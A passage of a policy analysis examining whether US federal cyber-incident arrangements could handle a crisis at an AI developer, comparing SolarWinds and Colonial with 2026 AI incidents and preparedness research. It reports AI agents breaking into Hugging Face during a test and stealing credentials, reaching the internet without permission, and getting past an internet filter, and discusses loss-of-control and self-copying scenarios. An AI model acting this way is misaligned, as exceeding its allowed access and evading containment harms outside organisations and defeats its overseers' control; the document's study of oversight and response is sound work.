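There is no public sign that federal agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group for any of these incidents. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions the affected companies, outside lawyers and security consultants, but no US government agency. The FBI or CISA may have worked with either company privately.

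The nearest thing to a formal response came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump unveiled on October 4. The name uses his preferred term for AI, which an executive order now tells agencies to use as well, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. On October 9, the day Anthropic published its second set of cases, the force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty. No statute backs the demand, so compliance may depend on how much a company values the White House's goodwill.

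The force is a standing body with duties across the industry, unlike a UCG. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI had no such process to use in July.

On October 16, 87 days after OpenAI's public notice, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices. During SolarWinds, the FBI published a coordinated warning 13 days after FireEye's announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because the Russian intruders were still active in December 2020, whereas OpenAI had stopped the tests at issue by late July.

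NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine the limits its operator has set. An agent acting on an outside attacker's instructions does not qualify. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the incident in May, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, would probably have met the definition.

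The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also asks them to meet any existing duty to report to CISA, and to volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A developer following it would therefore report to up to three agencies, in addition to whatever process Michael designs. In 2021, SolarWinds' chief executive had asked for a single agency that would inform the others.

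Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. It tells developers to work with victims, but because the practice is voluntary, a hospital or small company can't insist on it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin about a meeting the previous May, lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

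Australia moved faster once its leaders knew about the Medicare breach. Within days, Albanese announced a task force led by his department, with the signals agency, the cybersecurity coordinator and the national AI Safety Institute among its members. By November 10 the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the resulting review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian. It plans a new AI safety regulator and will consider requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time. It is also considering a criminal offense for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. OpenAI told the October inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

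## Whether the cyber system would serve in an AI crisis

Faster reports from AI developers would help only if somebody in government could act on them. CISA acted quickly against Orion because Congress had already given it the power to order civilian agencies to disconnect a dangerous product. Officials and researchers disagree about whether the same system could handle a failure at an AI company, partly because they have different failures in mind.

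### Adding AI to the cyber system

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House chose to add AI to the existing arrangements. CyberScoop described the aim as a better response to "active cyber incidents involving AI systems". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models, to work with industry on standards and equipment for incident-response teams. It also encouraged CISA to revise its response playbooks, the instructions agencies follow after a breach.

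Under the revised playbooks, an agency's chief information security officer would have to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. The White House also proposed a center where government and industry could share warnings about AI threats. AEI's *AI in the Cyber Trenches* compares it to the centers that energy, finance and transportation companies already use.

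These changes would fix a weakness, because a chief AI officer is more likely than a security officer to know which of an agency's programs depend on a particular model. But agencies use the playbooks to respond to incidents in their own systems, so revising the playbooks would not give anyone authority over the company that built the model.

Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wants to strengthen the cyber system. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, he imagines an attack in 2030 that cuts off power, banking, telephones and air travel at once. He argues that CISA would coordinate the national response but "lacks clear authoritative powers to direct other government entities". He would give a lead agency such as CISA more authority and set up a physical operations center for the UCG, where CISA, the FBI,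 the Energy Department, the military, intelligence agencies and states could work face to face if digital communications failed.

Faulhaber bases his argument on the imagined attack and mentions recent incidents only in general terms. The SolarWinds response supports part of his claim. CISA could order other agencies to disconnect Orion, but it could not order the FBI to release evidence or the Energy Department to send staff. A shared room might have spared the SolarWinds group some of the work of passing information by hand, but it would not have settled who decides when to release it.

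His scenario begins with an attacker who uses AI as a weapon, so it closely resembles incidents the cyber system already handles. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any outside attacker. PPD-41 could cover such a case, since the opening of the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. But threat response, the FBI's part of the system, assumes there is a hostile actor to identify and disrupt.

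### A separate emergency office

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worked through three invented emergencies:

- A developer uses an AI system to speed up its own research and loses control of it.
- A foreign power steals a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, which are enough to run a copy of it.
- Users get around the safeguards on a freely downloadable model and develop biological weapons with its help.

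They concluded that a warning could fail at three points. Officials might never receive it. A junior official might receive it and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who doesn't see the danger. And senior officials who do see the danger might have no plan.

They proposed several remedies for late or missing warnings. Officials would regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, and trained staff would answer a hotline for AI emergencies. The government would also post auditors inside the companies, as it posts resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the White House pandemic preparedness office created after COVID-19, would make forecasts and plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president's security advisers.

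Under the proposal for the first emergency, the government would halt the AI system's development, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours of detecting the danger. The proposal does not name a law that officials would use to order the halt.

The researchers used scenario analysis, so their findings depend on the scenarios they chose and on five assumptions about AI, such as that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They defend these as plausible but do not estimate their likelihood. Events in 2026 support their point about passing on warnings. For example, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Nothing has tested their account of how a developer might lose control of a self-improving system.

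### Naming a lead before the crisis

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments can predict which AI emergency will come. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they propose that governments instead list the tasks they must be able to perform across many possible crises. They cite Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

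The researchers define a capability as an action applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means limiting a model that is already in use. They listed 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. For each pair they asked, among other things, whether a government could use the capability in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The full exercise is large:

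- 65 capabilities × 28 scenarios = 1,820 pairs to judge
- 13 capabilities × 28 scenarios = 364 pairs in the pilot, or one-fifth of the total

In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. Existing institutions partly covered cyber and biological threats but not loss of control.

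This is the most direct answer to whether the cyber system would serve in an AI crisis, but the evidence is thin. The research team chose the scenarios and rated the capabilities itself, each at most twice. It had in mind a generally competent government rather than the United States in particular. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the results tentative.

They also compared rules for choosing what to prepare. Bringing institutions together ranked near the top under most rules because it helped in many scenarios and seldom backfired. But when they counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, it passed in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. Similarly, in the SolarWinds response, the UCG helped agencies work together, but CISA's order to disconnect Orion cut off the attackers' access.

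Their first practical recommendation is to assign a lead institution to each class of crisis in advance, which would take few resources. Doing so might have prevented the argument over whether the Energy Department or CISA should have led the response to Colonial. Ihme and colleagues want one permanent lead agency for cyber incidents, to provide the same certainty.

Assigning a lead agency to each class of incident helps only if officials can tell which class they are facing. For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. An agency assigned to cyberattacks would have taken the case first, and might have had to hand it over once OpenAI recognized its own agents.

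### Who can stop the system

Colonial's employees stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes, and the shutdown caused much of the public harm. If an AI system is breaking into other organizations' computers, the harm continues until somebody stops it. The company running the system is best placed to do that but may have less reason to. A safety rule let any Colonial employee stop work, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27, after an alert, that a hacking test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the first of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, the safety staff ask for a pause and their leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival will get ahead.

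In August and September 2026, two developers did pause:

- OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until August 28.
- Anthropic reported on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.
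- On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India, and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

The companies made these decisions themselves, and the pauses are evidence against Mengesha and colleagues' claim that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of acting alone. Mengesha and colleagues also note that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown depend on what rivals verifiably do. Anthropic paused in August anyway, so in practice the condition may apply only to longer or broader slowdowns.

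The pauses are weaker evidence that developers would stop in time. They came after incidents, covered only part of each company's work, and lasted as long as that company chose. OpenAI's agent got past the internet filter 23 days after the company let its largest run go ahead. It is unclear whether this happened in the same run, but OpenAI had evidently judged it safe to proceed and found another gap within a month.

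The government had no licensing system it could have used to require a pause. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of AI models before release, according to The National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The NSA and CISA are to identify models with advanced hacking ability, whose developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

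Officials had options narrower than a general power to halt training. CISA could have ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a faulty model from their systems, as it did with Orion. The June order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to access data illegally, and prosecutors might have asked a court to restrain a company.

The government also had no obvious way to prevent a pause. Trump opposed slowing AI development, but OpenAI did not need his approval to pause. The Defense Production Act would have been as poorly suited to making a developer run a model it thought unsafe as to making Colonial run its pipeline.

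On November 4, more than three months after the Hugging Face attack, Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force said the force would publish the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Companies and officials apparently still had no shared understanding of the government's powers.

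Stopping an AI system could do the kind of harm that Colonial's shutdown did. A pause in training would mostly hurt the developer, but switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on would also hurt their patients and customers. Emergency repairs can be disruptive too. In November 2026, outages hit banks, airlines and federal agencies. A Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributed them to patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. An official with the power to order a shutdown would need to know who depends on the model as well as how dangerous it is.

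### An attack that lasted three days

The agencies announced the SolarWinds group three days after CISA ordered Orion disconnected. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. The table shows when agencies would have announced a group for that attack if they had again taken three days.

| Starting point | Date | Group announced |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | July 11 | July 14 |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | July 13 to 16 | July 16 to 19 |
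| OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | July 20 | July 23 |

Even in the best case, the announcement would have come the day after the attack ended. That delay matters less because agencies can act before a group is formed. The FBI and CISA were on a call with Colonial within about seven hours of the company finding the ransom note. At that speed they could have warned other companies on July 11, but only if somebody had recognized the attack and called the agencies.

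Federal agencies could not have stopped the AI agents, but OpenAI could switch them off and Hugging Face could cancel the credentials the agents had stolen. Federal coordination might have been more useful in the following week, when the two companies were investigating the same attack without knowing it. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion. If OpenAI had also reported the odd activity in its systems on July 19, an office with both reports might have connected them, though OpenAI made the connection a day later.

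Wasil and colleagues' 48-hour target is also long for a three-day attack. Even if officials had known of the first break-in immediately, the 48 hours would have run out on the last day of the attack. But the target is meant for a different emergency, in which an AI system improves itself over days to months. A group that met daily, as the SolarWinds group did at first, could be valuable in a crisis of that length.

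Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, told a conference in October that agencies no longer have "that luxury of time" to react after an incident. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that agencies' security chiefs are preparing their second government-wide exercise. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular drills. But security chiefs defend their own agencies' networks, so the exercise may teach them little about dealing with an AI developer whose system is out of control.

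### Listing every copy and user

SolarWinds could estimate how many customers might have downloaded the infected Orion updates, and CISA could require each civilian agency to report whether it had them. How far anyone could do the same for a faulty AI model depends on how its developer distributes it.

If an AI model runs only on computers that the developer controls, the developer can withdraw it from every user at once, whereas each Orion customer had to disconnect its own server. The developer also has a list of account holders. But an account may belong to a software company that has built the model into a product for thousands of other businesses, and the developer may not know who they are. To find out which of them a fault had harmed, the developer would have to ask each software company to check its own customers.

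If the developer has published the weights, nobody can list every copy, because anyone can copy, modify and share the files. Wasil and colleagues conclude that officials would have few options after release and should focus mostly on prevention. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has also warned that people can use open models for good or "nefarious" purposes once they are released, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Stolen weights pose the same problem, and a thief has a strong reason to hide the copies.

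Mengesha and colleagues describe a harder hypothetical, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who would detect the copy, which agency was responsible, and what legal power could make the cloud company shut it down. CISA's directive on Orion would be a poor precedent because it applied to federal agencies and contractors running systems for them, and most cloud customers are neither.

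Wasil and colleagues describe a 2023 order by President Biden that required companies with very large computing clusters to report that the clusters existed and where they were. This gave the government a partial list of places to look, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under his June 2026 order, the NSA and CISA can identify the models most capable of hacking, but this doesn't tell them who is running the models or where.

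CISA sorted networks with Orion by looking for signs that the attackers had gone further. It would also struggle to sort users of a faulty model this way, because an agency would need a record of what the model had done with its access. If the model worked through an employee's account, ordinary logs might not separate its actions from the employee's.

### The federal system in late 2026

PPD-41 still appears to govern who does what after a cyber incident. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* cites four people familiar with the matter who said the White House planned to re-examine it, along with policies on offensive cyber operations and critical infrastructure. The cyber strategy came out in March 2026, but there is no public sign of a new directive.

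The national response plan also dates from 2016. CISA marked its December 2024 draft update "pre-decisional", and the draft's references were current only as of October 2024. If CISA adopted the draft now, it would still need to add the AI bodies created since then.

CISA has had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, since February, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). On November 19, senators pressed the president's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about proposed budget and staff cuts. Six days later, the White House promised at least 400 hires, and Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports a plan for another 200 "mission-critical" staff. If all 600 are additions, they would replace about three-fifths of the nearly 1,000 employees CISA has lost since January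 2025.

In its October strategy, CISA said it would lead national coordination to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence", according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). The agency gave itself 180 days, until about April 2027, to write a plan for carrying out the strategy.

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in January 2021, after the SolarWinds breach came to light, and it was still vacant when Colonial shut its pipeline. The post again had no confirmed holder in late 2026. Sean Cairncross lost the job that November, days after outages that halted air travel nationwide and disrupted Microsoft email and an NSA network. Clayton said the outages were separate technical problems, not a coordinated attack. Reports disagree about who is filling in, which officials would need to know in an emergency. *Cyber Director Cairncross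 out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) and *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* (The Straits Times) name Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the temporary replacement. Townhall reports that Clayton is filling in while Davies awaits a Senate vote.

Clayton is also director of national intelligence. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Michael. None of the four leaders is from CISA or the FBI, although those agencies do most of the response work under PPD-41.

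Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the force's charter calls for a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". If the force follows that instruction, its recommendations, due around February 1, 2027, will not include a new power to halt a developer's system.

The force's position on reporting is also unclear. On October 9 it described disclosure as a national security obligation (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). Eight days later it was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Clayton said that after the visa applications came to light, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations affected.

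The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new body will coordinate the department's AI cases and represent it in dealings with the force. The memorandum that created it focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, so the department's task force is better suited to an attack that uses AI than to an accident at a developer.

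The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee overseeing those teams to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The accord is voluntary, and a committee that reviews compliance would help little in the first hours of an emergency.

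If a serious incident began at an AI developer before February, Clayton would probably be among the first officials involved. His intelligence office would be part of any UCG, and he leads the force that told developers to report. The FBI and CISA would keep their usual roles under PPD-41, but it is unclear whether they or the force would direct the government's dealings with the company.
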